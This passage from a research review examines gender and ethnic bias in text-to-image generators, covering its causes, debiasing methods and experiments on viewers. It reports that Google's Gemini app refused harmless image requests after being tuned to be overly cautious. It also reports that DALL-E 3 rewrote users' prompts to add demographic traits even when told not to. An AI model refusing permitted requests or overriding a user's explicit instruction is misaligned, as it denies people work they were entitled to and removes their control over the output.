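| Captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 | 3.59 |

Matching the captions to the prompts removed about two-thirds of the apparent amplification. With the training captions themselves as prompts, version 1.4 showed only 0.68 points of amplification.

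That last number is less impressive than it looks because many of the captions state the person's sex. The model followed those captions 98% of the time, so it had little opportunity to amplify anything. For captions that don't mention sex, the figure was 2.05 points. The best estimate for the short prompts people type is probably 4.35 points, but this is an average of results that ranged from 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" to 8.72 for "A portrait photo of". The researchers also left out jobs that leaned toward one sex in the training data and the other in the output.

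These findings change the remedy, even though a user who asks for an engineer still gets a woman only one time in ten. If half of the mechanics in the training pictures were women but caption writers wrote captions as they do now, women would still be only 31% of the mechanics whose captions don't mention sex. Adding pictures of women would therefore fix only part of the problem. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting the training captions to resemble real prompts.

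### Associations in the text encoder

The skew could also enter when the text encoder turns the prompt into numbers. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *T2IAT*, adapted a psychological test that measures how readily people link concepts, such as women with family. They generated pictures from a neutral prompt and from versions that added male or female words. The association of a neutral picture $x$ is

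$$\text{Asc}(x)=\underset{a}{\text{mean}}\,\cos(x,a)-\underset{b}{\text{mean}}\,\cos(x,b)$$

where $a$ runs over the male pictures and $b$ over the female ones, with similarity measured by CLIP. A positive score means that the neutral picture looks more like the male version. The same method works for other pairs of attributes, such as pleasant and unpleasant. Wang and colleagues ran eight comparisons on Stable Diffusion 2.1:

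| Comparison | Attribute tested | Effect size $d$ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | Pleasant | 1.49 | below 0.001 |
| Musical instruments and weapons | Pleasant | 0.53 | 0.118 |
| Straight and gay | Pleasant | 1.11 | 0.003 |
| Light and dark skin | Pleasant | −1.24 | 0.019 |
| European American and African American names | Pleasant | 0.32 | 0.270 |
| Judaism and Christianity | Pleasant | −0.10 | 0.442 |
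| Careers and family | Male | 0.64 | below 0.001 |
| Science and arts | Male | 0.19 | 0.200 |

A positive effect means the first concept has the stronger link to the attribute. With eight tests, only p-values below about 0.006 are convincing, and only the results for flowers, straight people and careers meet that threshold. Dark skin was closer to "pleasant", contrary to the usual stereotype.

The score can also miss a skew that people notice. Three students judged 75% of the science pictures and 30% of the arts pictures to be closer to "male", a wider gap than for careers and family (75% and 40%). Yet the score showed no significant difference between science and arts. One likely reason is that CLIP compares whole pictures, including the equipment and background.

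Wang and colleagues then calculated the same score from the encoded prompts alone. For most jobs, the association was stronger in the pictures than in the text, which they describe as amplification. Their main example is the computer programmer, whose score went from −0.0039 in the text to 0.0186 in the pictures. But a negative score indicates a female association, so the image model reversed a very slight association instead of amplifying it. The score for chef also changed from female to male. Text similarities and picture similarities are also on different scales, so a larger score need not mean a larger bias. The comparison does show that the gender association in the encoded prompt doesn't fully determine who appears in the picture.

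*LightFair* (2025) provides stronger evidence that the encoder matters. Across 80 jobs with 500 pictures each, the pictures were more skewed when the encoder placed the prompt closer to pictures of one sex than the other. For example, it placed "CEO" closer to men and "nurse" closer to women. Adjusting the encoder without changing the image model reduced the skew. *FAIRT2V* (2026) reports a similar correlation for 16 jobs in video generators.

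So developers can reduce the skew by changing the encoder, but that doesn't prove the skew originated there. A change to one component can compensate for skew in another, and both components learned from similar images from the web.

### Guidance towards typical pictures

Guidance, which exaggerates the difference a prompt makes, can also change who appears. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, start from the distribution that guidance aims for:

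$$p_w(x) \propto p(x)\,p(y \mid x)^w$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability of picture $x$ without a prompt, $p(y \mid x)$ is how well the prompt $y$ fits it, and $w$ is the guidance strength. Suppose men and women are equally likely without a prompt, and "doctor" fits every picture of a man 1.2 times as well as every picture of a woman. With $w = 1$, men would be 55% of the doctors. With $w = 7.5$, the default for Stable Diffusion 1.5, this ratio grows to $1.2^{7.5} \approx 3.9$, and men would be 80% of the doctors.

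Kim and colleagues generated pictures of 33 jobs at five strengths of guidance. In FLUX.2, the share of women in pictures of a job varied by an average of 15.9 percentage points between strengths. Stronger guidance increased the majority sex's share in 96% of tests of jobs that men dominate in the US workforce, but in only 40% of tests of jobs that women dominate.

They traced this asymmetry to the empty prompt. With no prompt, FLUX.2 and Stable Diffusion 3 lean towards women, and because guidance pushes away from the empty-prompt prediction, it pushes towards men. When the researchers shifted the empty prompt towards "male", the gap between male and female amplification fell from 8.2 to 4.7 points in FLUX.2 and from 3.8 to 0.3 in Stable Diffusion 3. The trained model stayed the same, so this is better causal evidence than a correlation with the training data. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos,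 Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that sampling settings can raise or lower bias in a fixed model.

These results are compatible with the small amplification that remained in Seshadri and colleagues' analysis, since they studied older models. Most of the effect of guidance appears at low strengths, and the effect may be larger in newer models.

CLIP's higher scores for stereotyped pictures could also affect which version of a model a developer releases. Kuchlous et al. (2024) found in *Bias Begets Bias* that CLIP gives demographically balanced models lower scores for matching the prompt.

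### Filtering, retraining and steering

Filtering or rebalancing the training data has the least direct evidence of the possible corrections. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues note in their 2026 survey, *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, that retraining a model from scratch is often too expensive, and that curation alone may leave it less able to handle new subjects. Girrbach and colleagues provide labels that could be used to build a rebalanced dataset, but they leave experiments with one to future work.

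Fine-tuning, which adjusts a model after its main training, takes less computation than training it again. Kim and colleagues tested two existing methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, one that trains the model towards a balanced output and one that edits particular associations. Both had been tuned for a guidance strength of 7.5. Across other strengths, the share of women drifted by 19.3 points with the first method and 13.2 with the second. Correcting the guidance as well cut the drift to 9.4 and 7.6 points, with similar image quality.

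A fairness result at one setting may therefore not hold at another. Checking every setting takes a lot of computation. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that each combination of prompt, guidance strength and random start needs its own complete run.

Correcting the guidance alone is not enough either. In the unmodified FLUX.2, it reduced the average distance from equal shares, measured at each job's worst setting, from 44 to 36 percentage points, which is still equivalent to a split of 86 to 14.

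Steering adjusts each image as the model generates it. *Debiasing Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that Stable Diffusion drew 74% men for prompts about a "person", and that steering reduced the imbalance to the equivalent of about a 51 to 49 split.

*Debias Anything* (2026) shows the effect of steering on individual pictures. From six random starts, Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew five men and one woman as doctors, and six men as firefighters. With the same starts and steering towards equal shares, two of the doctors and three of the firefighters changed sex, while their clothing, pose, background and expression stayed the same. Six pictures of each occupation are only an illustration, but they show that the method leaves the rest of the scene alone. This is an advantage, though it also means the method wouldn't remove a stereotyped setting or costume.

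Steering slows generation because it adds calculations at each step. Kim, Kim and Baik (2026), in *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, say that earlier methods also often lowered image quality or fidelity to the prompt. Their method adjusts the encoded prompt during generation to limit these losses. *LightFair* uses its corrected encoder only in the later steps, after the broad composition has formed.

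These methods also need access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't apply them to closed products. Smith and colleagues add that the field has no standard benchmark for corrections, and that the code for some important methods is unavailable. Developers therefore have little reliable basis for choosing between methods.

### Prompt rewriting in practice

A provider can change the output by adding a sex or ethnicity to the prompt, without changing the image model. Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, observed the results of this method in DALL-E 3. They requested 50 pictures for each of 30 roles from DALL-E 3, Meta's Emu and two Stable Diffusion models, and classified the people by eye. The table shows the percentage of women for three of the roles.

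| Role | Stable Cascade | Stable Diffusion XL | Emu | DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 0 | 2 | 18 | 82 |
| CEO | 0 | 0 | 2 | 78 |
| Scientist | 0 | 4 | 32 | 76 |

DALL-E 3 drew more women than men in 28 of the 30 roles, reversing the imbalance in most of them. The data scientists in the published sample were all women. Women made up 73% of DALL-E 3's pilots, compared with 5.8% of real airline pilots in the survey that Hammad and Sowah cite.

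The rewritten prompts returned by OpenAI's interface suggest that rewriting caused the reversal. "A Doctor" became a paragraph about a South Asian woman in a well-lit clinic. When the researchers told the system not to modify the prompt, it still did, this time describing a Middle Eastern man in his forties. In both cases, the text specified the doctor's sex before it reached the image model. Counting how many rewritten prompts specified a woman would show whether rewriting explains the whole reversal.

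The rewriting doesn't seem to affect all prompts equally. In Baum and Villasenor's test of the same product, it added no demographic details to the prompt "a successful person", and the images showed only young white men. The difference could come from the prompt's wording or from a change to the product between the tests. Either way, the image model is still skewed, and the skew reappears whenever the rewriting doesn't specify a trait.

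Emu's results suggest that it uses a different kind of hidden context, the country of the user's phone number. When the researchers used a Pakistani number, 86% of Emu's pictures of politicians contained a Pakistani flag, and with a Ghanaian number they contained Ghanaian flags. Meta has not confirmed that it uses this information. Local context can make the response to a generic prompt more relevant, but a user in Pakistan who wants a picture of a foreign politician would have to counteract it.

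### Diversity instructions from users

Users can also ask for diversity themselves. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) gave five generators two versions of a prompt for each of five jobs, a neutral one such as "A CEO in an office" and one with explicit instructions about diversity. They made ten pictures for each version, and human annotators labelled them. The table shows the percentage of women before and after the instructions.

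| Generator | CEO | Nurse | Software engineer | Teacher | Athlete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 70 → 100 | 30 → 29 | 60 → 100 | 70 → 60 | 90 → 71 |
| Imagen 4.0 | 50 → 90 | 100 → 40 | 0 → 90 | 100 → 100 | 40 → 100 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 56 → 33 | 100 → 100 | 0 → 43 | 90 → 100 | 40 → 22 |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo | 0 → 60 | 100 → 100 | 0 → 30 | 100 → 100 | 0 → 100 |
| Grok-2 Image | 0 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 0 → 10 |

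DALL-E 3 drew mostly Asian people even from neutral prompts. The instructions made its CEOs more ethnically varied (40% Asian, 20% Black and 40% white), but all of them were women. With the instructions, its software engineers were all Asian women.

Google's Imagen 4.0 changed more than most generators. The software engineers in its images had all been white men, but afterwards 90% were women and 10% were white. It was the only generator whose nurses went from all women to a mix of women and men. Its CEOs, however, went from all white to 89% Asian and 11% Black.

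With the instructions, FLUX.1's software engineers were equal thirds Asian, Black and white, but the share of women among its CEOs and athletes fell. Stable Diffusion XL Turbo showed no white people in any job, and in four of the five jobs everyone belonged to a single ethnic group. Grok-2's CEOs and software engineers went from all men to all women, but 90% of its athletes were still men.

Averaging the 25 combinations of generator and job shows why such results can mislead. The instructions raised women's overall share from 52% to 75%, moving an almost even total away from equality. The average distance from equal shares within a job barely changed, falling from 37.0 to 36.6 points. Before the instructions, 15 sets showed only one gender, eight of them only men and seven only women. Afterwards, 13 sets did, all of them showing only women.

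This is likely because the generator makes each picture separately. A single portrait can't be diverse, so an instruction to be diverse probably works as an instruction to avoid the stereotypical figure. Ten portraits made this way show ten people who all differ from the stereotype in the same way.

The individual percentages are very uncertain. If all ten pictures showed women, the true share of men could still be as high as 26%, and some percentages imply that fewer than ten pictures were counted. Raza and colleagues ran no significance tests. Even so, the changes were large and went in opposite directions across the generators, so it is hard to recommend one instruction for all of them.

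### Gemini in February 2024

The best known overcorrection involved Google's Gemini app, which began generating pictures of people in early February 2024. Within three weeks, users were sharing its pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) reports that Gemini also appeared to refuse requests for pictures of white people. Google paused the app's ability to generate pictures of people on 22 February.

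The next day, Google's senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) published an explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, in which he admitted that some pictures were "inaccurate or even offensive". Google had tuned the feature to avoid the failures of earlier generators, such as violent or sexually explicit pictures and pictures of real people. It had also tuned the feature to show a wide range of people.

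According to Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*, Raghavan said the false historical scenes arose because the tuning meant to show a range of people "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a ...". He said the model refused harmless prompts because it had become "way more cautious" than Google intended.

Neither "a doctor" nor "German soldiers in 1943" specifies an ethnicity, but the time and place in the second prompt largely determine who should appear. A correction that only checks whether the prompt states an ethnicity will add variety to both. To depict the soldiers accurately, the system also has to account for what the context implies.

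Google's account is vague about the mechanism, since "tuning" could mean further training, added instructions or both. Google does place the problem in its product, the Gemini app, which Raghavan, as quoted by Thurrott, described as separate from the company's underlying models. The app's image feature ran on Imagen 2, which drew only one perceived gender for half of Google's test prompts. This result suggests why the company wanted a correction.

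Google first paused the feature for internal testing and warned that it might still produce inaccurate pictures, according to Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation*. Raghavan said that a request for "a Black teacher in a classroom" or a white veterinarian with a dog should produce exactly that. In a memo to staff quoted by Michigan Public (2024), chief executive Sundar Pichai promised structural changes, new product guidelines, better launch processes and more testing.

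These were plans, and they don't show what Google changed in the software. The pictures did change. Gemini had earlier added variety where it was inaccurate, but in Balestri's 2026 test of neutral prompts, where variety would have been harmless, it drew almost only white people.

### What developers disclose

Google's report on Imagen 3 is the most useful developer document discussed so far because it measures variety for each prompt as well as overall totals. But it sets no threshold for acceptable results. Smith and colleagues find the same gap in research, where studies often state an ideal, such as equal shares, without specifying how large a deviation is acceptable.

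OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 has no comparable measurement. Developers can sometimes read OpenAI's rewritten prompts, but each one explains only one picture. To judge the correction, an outsider would need to know how often the product adds a woman or an Asian person across millions of requests.

Information about training data is also scarce. Hammad and Sowah note that OpenAI has not released details of the pictures used for DALL-E, and that Meta has published little about Emu's. Stable Diffusion's data is public, so researchers could trace its skew to captions and word associations. The same causes plausibly operate in the leading commercial products, but this is untested.

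### Averages, variety and cost

Fine-tuning and corrected guidance change the probability that a picture shows a man or a woman, and can increase variety within each job, without altering the user's prompt. The burden falls mainly on the developer, who has to test many settings and may lose some image quality. Both methods are also hard to target, because a model trained to balance "doctor" may produce a balanced group even where that would be inaccurate. Tests that use only job titles as prompts can't detect this failure.

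Images in a set will vary only if the system chooses people's traits at random or coordinates them across the set. Some rewriting methods described by Smith and colleagues detect a neutral job title and add a randomly chosen sex or ethnicity. With equal odds for men and women, a set of four pictures would still show only one sex one time in eight. A system that makes all four together could assign two men and two women. A fixed instruction such as "show diversity" neither randomizes nor coordinates, which may be why it so often produced a new uniform set for Raza and colleagues.

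Rewriting prompts is the cheapest correction and the quickest to change, but it takes the most control from the user. DALL-E 3 rewrote a prompt even when instructed not to, and Gemini added variety that contradicted the scene. A better design would choose people's characteristics at random only when neither the wording nor the context determines them, and would let the user see and edit the result. The developer would still have to choose the probabilities, and experiments on generators can't determine what those should be.

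## Experiments on viewers: whether the images change beliefs and choices

Correcting a generator has drawbacks, and the case for doing it depends partly on whether skewed pictures affect the people who see them. To test this, researchers randomly assign people to see either skewed pictures or something else, then ask both groups the same questions. Most experiments so far took place online, in a single session, with American adults.

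### Generated beauty and real job applicants

The most recent experiment, from October 2026, appears in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*. The paper's audit of 27 generators produced 51,300 faces. The standard prompt named an ethnic or national group, a sex and a job, and asked for the person to face the camera. With this prompt, each generator made five pictures for every combination of 14 groups, two sexes and eight jobs, or 1,120 pictures. The remaining pictures came from prompts that left out the group, the sex or the job, and no prompt mentioned looks.

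The researchers asked 550 US adults to rate the attractiveness of 1,374 generated and photographed faces on a scale from 1 to 7. The photographs averaged 3.10. Faces from all 23 generators with at least ten rated faces averaged higher, by 0.34 to 2.06 points. Newer versions didn't consistently score closer to the photographs. The gap fell from 2.06 to 1.81 points between two OpenAI models, but grew from 0.97 to 1.62 over three versions of Midjourney.

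Software trained on human judgements of beauty scored the full set. On both main measures, every generator's faces for "White" prompts scored higher than its faces for "Black" and "Nigerian" prompts. The software itself might favour white faces, so the researchers also ran it on photographs of real people. The gap between white and Black faces in the photographs was 0.23 on one measure and 0.38 on the other, compared with 0.61 and 0.74 among generated faces. The generators therefore seem to widen the gap. However, the first measure's correlation with human ratings was only 0.48, just below the minimum of 0.50 the researchers had set in advance.

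The "transmits" in the title refers to a separate hiring experiment with 570 US adults. Participants all rated the same four applicants for a job as a Customer Success Associate, then rated 20 more. Everyone saw the same real photographs for 12 of these. The other eight had the same written qualifications in every group, but one group saw ordinary photographs, another saw lightly retouched versions of them, and the third saw AI-generated faces. The researchers tested whether these eight pictures changed how participants judged the 12 applicants with real photographs.

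Participants who saw the generated faces would have interviewed 72.5% of the 12, compared with 77.4% in the group that saw ordinary photographs. They also rated the 12 lower by 0.15 points out of 7 on hireability and 0.17 on trustworthiness. Retouched photographs had no such effect. The evidence is strongest for trustworthiness (p = 0.011, after correction for testing three outcomes) and weaker for hireability and interview choices (p = 0.037 for each).

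The most likely explanation is that ordinary people look plainer next to beautiful ones. Suspicion of the generated faces is a less likely explanation. Raters in a separate test did recognise these eight faces as AI in 79% of their judgements, but participants rated the applicants with generated faces as slightly more trustworthy than those with ordinary photographs.

The researchers picked faces with high ratings, averaging 5.75 compared with 2.99 for the ordinary photographs. That 2.76-point difference is larger than the average gap for any generator in the audit, so the experiment tested an extreme version of what generators produce. The effect didn't clearly grow as participants saw more generated faces.

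This effect also differs from the one critics of stereotyped output usually have in mind. The main results average over all 12 real applicants, so they don't show whether viewers absorbed the generators' racial ranking and marked down Black applicants more than white ones. If every applicant's rating fell equally, an employer who always interviews the top five would still choose the same five. Applicants would lose out if the employer required a minimum rating, or if a rival used a generated portrait, since participants rated applicants with generated faces 0.16 points more hireable than those with ordinary photographs.

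### Who looks like a financial manager

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested a more familiar stereotype. They asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for 100 headshots of a financial manager, and 85 showed white men. Their 100 participants first completed 100 rounds of a task. In each round, they saw photographs of six real people, a man and a woman from each of three groups (white, Asian and Black), and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager.

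Half of the participants then looked at 100 sets of three generated headshots for 1.5 seconds per set, or two and a half minutes in total. The other half saw abstract fractal patterns. Everyone repeated the choice task immediately afterwards.

| Group | Chose the white man before | Chose the white man after |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the generated managers | 32.4% | 38.2% |
| Saw fractals | 28.4% | 27.3% |

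The change differed between the groups by about seven percentage points, or 0.46 standard deviations, with a 95% range from 1 to 13 points. More than half of the white men's gain came from a drop in the share of Asian women, from 20.2% to 17.1%. A follow-up experiment with a slightly different task replicated the result.

Because the control group saw fractals, the experiment can't separate the effect of skewed pictures of managers from the effect of seeing pictures of managers at all. A group that saw a balanced set of generated managers would have been a better comparison. Anyone who saw 300 headshots of managers could also guess what the researchers expected, while the fractal group had no hint of the study's purpose.

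The choice task measures predictions, not preferences or beliefs about each group's share. Someone who thinks white men are the largest of the six groups, even at 30%, would do best by choosing the white man every time. A six-point shift in choices may therefore reflect a much smaller change in belief or a larger one.

### Estimates after six faces

*AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024) included the comparison that Glickman and Sharot lacked. In four experiments with US participants, each person saw six generated faces, either from standard Stable Diffusion XL or from versions the researchers had adjusted to produce more varied faces. Participants answered questions about each face and then gave an estimate. For each estimate, another 135 people gave theirs without seeing any faces.

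| Less varied set | More varied set | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Six white people in one job | One person from each of six ethnic groups | Share of US workers in that job who are white |
| Six men in one job | Three men and three women | Share of US workers in that job who are men |
| Six bearded Middle Eastern men | Men with varying facial hair | Share of Middle Eastern men with beards |
| Six Middle Eastern women with head covers | Three with head covers and three without | Share of Middle Eastern women who wear them |

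Seeing varied faces lowered all four estimates compared with seeing no faces. Seeing uniform faces raised three of them, but seeing six white faces didn't significantly change the estimated share of white workers. The main text gives the direction and significance of these differences but not their size.

Six faces is a remarkably small number to have had this effect, but the procedure probably helped. Participants had to state the apparent race and sex of each face before estimating the share of white workers, which made it fairly obvious what the faces had in common. Some participants may simply have treated the six faces as a sample and based their estimates on them.

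AlDahoul and colleagues describe lower estimates as less biased, but an estimate can become both less stereotyped and less accurate. For example, seeing images of six journalists from six ethnic groups could lead someone to underestimate how many American journalists are white.

Participants in the experiments gave similar estimates whether the researchers said the pictures came from AI or from an artist. This suggests that an "AI-generated" label wouldn't protect viewers. But the researchers didn't say in either case that the people were real, so the test doesn't show whether viewers would give a generated picture less weight than a photograph.

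In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, the source did matter. Participants judged whether groups of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw answers that leaned towards "sad". Their judgements drifted further towards "sad" when they believed the answers came from AI than when they believed the same answers came from a person. The AI was giving advice in this experiment, and people may consider the source when they weigh advice but not when they look at pictures.

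### A larger study finds no harm

In the largest set of exposure experiments, with 1,881 US participants, stereotyped pictures did not increase participants' bias on average. Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025), in *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias*, told participants that they were testing a new image generator. Participants selected prompts from a list and saw four pictures for each. The list included 12 jobs, six stereotypically male (such as physicist) and six stereotypically female (such as nurse). All the pictures came from Stable Diffusion XL, but the researchers controlled how many showed men and women. A comparison group saw only objects, such as books and DVDs.

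Participants then took an implicit association test, which infers mental associations from how fast people sort words. Someone who links men with brilliance should sort faster when "he" and "genius" share a key than when "she" and "genius" do. The table shows the difference, in standard deviations, between each group's average score and that of the group that saw objects. Positive numbers mean a stronger link between men and brilliance.

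| Pictures for each job | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four fit the stereotype | −0.05 | | |
| Three of four fit | −0.13 | | |
| Two men and two women | +0.07 | | +0.08 |
| All four contradict it | −0.29 | −0.13 | +0.08 |

Neither stereotyped set strengthened the association. Based on the 95% ranges, the fully stereotyped set is unlikely to have increased it by more than 0.16 standard deviations, and the three-out-of-four set, which is closer to the generator's normal output, is unlikely to have increased it by more than 0.09. The researchers also asked Study 1 participants directly whether they associated brilliance with men, and the pictures made no difference to their answers.

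The only statistically significant difference in the table is the −0.29 for counter-stereotypical pictures in Study 1. According to the abstract, Study 2 also found lower bias than in the group that saw objects, but that difference wasn't significant (p = 0.246). The Study 2 result was barely significant when compared with a different group, which saw no pictures (p = 0.049). Weighting the three results in the bottom row by sample size gives an average of −0.11 (95% range about −0.23 to +0.01). Counter-stereotypical pictures may therefore have a small benefit, but this is far from established.

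Several things could explain why Sim and colleagues found no harm where Glickman and Sharot did. Participants in the Sim study saw 48 pictures of people, far fewer than 300. Association tests are also noisy. Sim and colleagues suggest that a bias already strong in the comparison group is hard to increase with so little exposure.

The most important difference is probably what the tests measured. Glickman and Sharot showed people images of financial managers and then asked about financial managers, whereas Sim and colleagues showed people images of physicists and nurses and then tested a general association between men and brilliance. Pictures may easily change an answer about the job they depict without changing what people think of women or men more broadly. If so, the harm is narrower than critics fear, though it could still affect people who apply for that job.

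Participants in Study 3 also chose which policy an image generator should follow. Matching the real workforce was the most popular choice (44%), followed by equal numbers of men and women (32%). Only 4% wanted pictures that reverse the stereotype. Women who had just seen objects mostly preferred matching the workforce, while those who had seen balanced or counter-stereotypical pictures leaned towards equal numbers. Men mostly preferred matching the workforce whatever they had seen.

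### Evidence from image search

Two studies of image search offer further evidence. According to Sim and colleagues' summary of the first, by Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), people who saw stereotyped search results for jobs favoured men more in hiring decisions than people who saw less stereotyped results. This tests the charge more directly than asking people who works in a job, because the participants chose between people.

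*Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) compared pictures with text. Of a nationally representative US sample, 423 people completed the task. Participants looked up 22 jobs on either Google Images or Google News and uploaded a picture or a description of each. A control group instead looked up unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. After each upload, participants rated which sex they associated with a job, from −1 for women to 1 for men.

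Ratings in the picture group were on average 0.06 further from zero than in either of the other groups. If the ratings were expected shares of men and women, that would be like moving from 60% men to 63%. The difference was much larger for some jobs, such as "model", which had an average rating of −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the picture group.

Participants in the experiment also took an association test immediately and, unusually for such research, again three days later. Both times, the picture group linked men with science and women with the liberal arts more strongly than the control group did. But the immediate difference between the picture and text groups wasn't significant (p = 0.09). Guilbeault and colleagues call their implicit bias results suggestive, partly because these scores varied more between their studies than direct ratings did.

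Generated pictures probably also have a stronger effect than text, since they too show details that a description can leave open. The effect could be even larger, because early generators were more skewed than image search for some jobs.

Other features of search may not carry over to image generators. Search results usually show real people, so viewers have some reason to treat them as evidence about the world. Search users also choose from a page of results, while a generator may return a single picture. Guilbeault and colleagues didn't vary how skewed the pictures were, so their results show that pictures strengthen associations more than text does, but not how much a balanced page of results would help.

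### Which picture a user keeps

In *Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content*, Gao, Xia and Zhong (2025) ran five experiments with 2,994 US adults on how people choose among generated pictures. Participants were more likely to select a stereotyped picture when more of the options were stereotyped. Their existing biases also affected their choices.

Making people aware of the stereotypes could lead them to avoid ones they considered harmful, but it didn't stop them from choosing ones that seemed harmless. Unbalanced content consists of pictures that seem harmless, such as a smiling female nurse. Gao and colleagues' findings therefore support changing the options users receive rather than relying on users to correct the pattern.

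### From one session to everyday life

These experiments show that pictures can influence some judgements, at least briefly. They are much weaker evidence of lasting social harm.

| Experiment | Pictures of people in the main exposure | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|
| *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* | 8 generated faces | Same session |
| Glickman and Sharot | 300 views of generated headshots | Same session |
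| AlDahoul and colleagues | 6 generated faces | Same session |
| Sim and colleagues | 48 generated pictures | About 10 weeks later, for some participants |
| Guilbeault and colleagues | Search results for 22 jobs | 3 days later |

The ten-week retest can't show how long a harmful effect lasts, because the stereotyped pictures had no measurable harmful effect. Glickman and Sharot say further research must establish whether the effect they found lasts. It could fade within minutes, since the answer that comes to mind most easily often changes that quickly. Repeated exposure could also strengthen it over years, but no experiment has tested that.

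Sim and colleagues found one hint of a long-term effect. In their first two studies, people who used image generators more often expressed more sexist views. The correlations were small (0.13 to 0.21 in the second study), and they don't show that the generators caused the views. People with sexist views might be more drawn to generators, or a third factor, such as online habits, might explain both.

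Outside the laboratory, generated pictures also compete with photographs, films, advertisements and colleagues. Suppose that generated pictures make up a fraction $g$ of all the pictures of financial managers that someone sees. If white men appear in a share $s_1$ of the generated pictures and $s_0$ of the others, adding the generated ones changes the overall share by

$$\Delta = g\,(s_1 - s_0)$$

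If white men make up 85% of the people in generated pictures and 60% in other pictures, and one picture in ten is generated, their overall share rises by only 2.5 percentage points. If half the pictures are generated, it rises by 12.5 points. The 60% and the two proportions of generated pictures are invented, because nobody seems to have measured how many generated pictures of people in various jobs an ordinary person sees. Without that number, researchers can't convert a laboratory effect into an estimate for society.

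A company that stops using generated pictures may go back to stock photographs with stereotypes of their own. The harm attributable to the generator is then only the difference between the harm from its pictures and the harm from the photographs.

Participants also had little at stake. They clicked on a face, moved a slider or recommended an interview for a job that didn't exist. A real employer has references, a budget and colleagues who may disagree, and any of these could outweigh a slight change in first impressions. Accountability might not help, though, since people can't correct for an influence they don't notice. In one of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, participants thought that an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, although the two had influenced them equally.

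Brief effects could still add up across a population, as Glickman and Sharot argue. Suppose that the five-point drop in interviews from the beauty experiment were real but vanished within an hour, and that one hiring decision in 100 followed such an exposure within that hour. About one decision in 2,000 would then change, or roughly 5,000 in ten million. Each of those 5,000 people would miss an interview and be unable to tell that a picture was the reason. The frequency is again a guess, and the experiment used unusually attractive faces, so the example favors the critics' case.

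Stereotyped pictures can probably shift viewers' answers about the jobs shown temporarily. Broader effects on attitudes are doubtful, and lasting effects on how people treat each other are unproven. The null result comes from a single team and mostly concerns one association, so it isn't strong evidence that everyday exposure is harmless.

### A study that could settle it

A convincing study would vary what people see over months as they use an image generator for their own purposes. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to six months of free access to one of three versions. For generic prompts, the first would keep the generator's defaults, the second would show equal numbers of men and women, and the third would match the national workforce. The default group would see nothing worse than what the product already shows its customers.

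The app would record how many pictures of people each volunteer saw. Volunteers would also let it occasionally sample the other pictures on their screens, which would supply the missing value of $g$. Random assignment should cover ethnicity as well as sex, since responses may differ by group. *Algorithmic bias in image-generating artificial intelligence* (Messingschlager and Appel, 2026) reports an experiment with 495 people in which responses to AI-generated pictures varied with the group portrayed.

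A separate research team would measure the outcomes before the study, at one and six months, and three months after access ended. The team would have no visible connection to the app, which would make it harder for volunteers to guess the expected answers. The volunteers would estimate who works in various jobs. They would also hire real freelancers for small tasks from a set of profiles and receive a bonus that depended on the quality of the work, so choosing on the basis of a stereotype would cost them money.

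The study would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations between two groups, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

people. For $d = 0.1$, about a fifth of Glickman and Sharot's effect, that is 1,568 per group. With three groups and a quarter of the volunteers dropping out, the researchers would have to recruit about 6,300 people. They should also state in advance what difference would be too small to matter, so that a null result could count against the charge.

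If the default group still hired fewer women in male-dominated jobs three months after access ended, that would be strong evidence of lasting harm. The design would miss effects on people who never use a generator but see what others publish. To measure those effects, researchers could randomise whole schools, giving each a careers website illustrated with either default or balanced pictures, and compare students' course enrolments a year later.

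## Interviews and surveys with the people portrayed

Experiments on viewers can't settle whether stereotyped pictures harm dignity, because an image can demean someone without changing what viewers believe. If a colleague mocks a blind man's competence in a meeting and nobody believes it, the man still has reason to complain. To learn about this kind of harm, researchers have to ask the people portrayed.

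The people portrayed can report a harm, such as being upset by a picture, or explain what is wrong with the picture. For reports of harm, it matters how many others would say the same, which small interview studies measure poorly. These studies are good for learning what is wrong with a picture, because one knowledgeable person is enough to point out, for example, that a generator drew a Braille display as a sheet of paper.

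### Rankings of "a person" and interviews about identity

Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2024), in *I don’t see myself represented here at all*, reused the prompts from Ghosh and Caliskan's "person" study. First, 133 users of the survey platform Prolific each looked at 50 pictures that Stable Diffusion 2.1 had made of "a person". They each chose 20 and arranged them in an eight-row diamond, with the picture closest to their expectations at the top and the one furthest from them at the bottom. These participants judged the generator's default person rather than pictures of their own groups.

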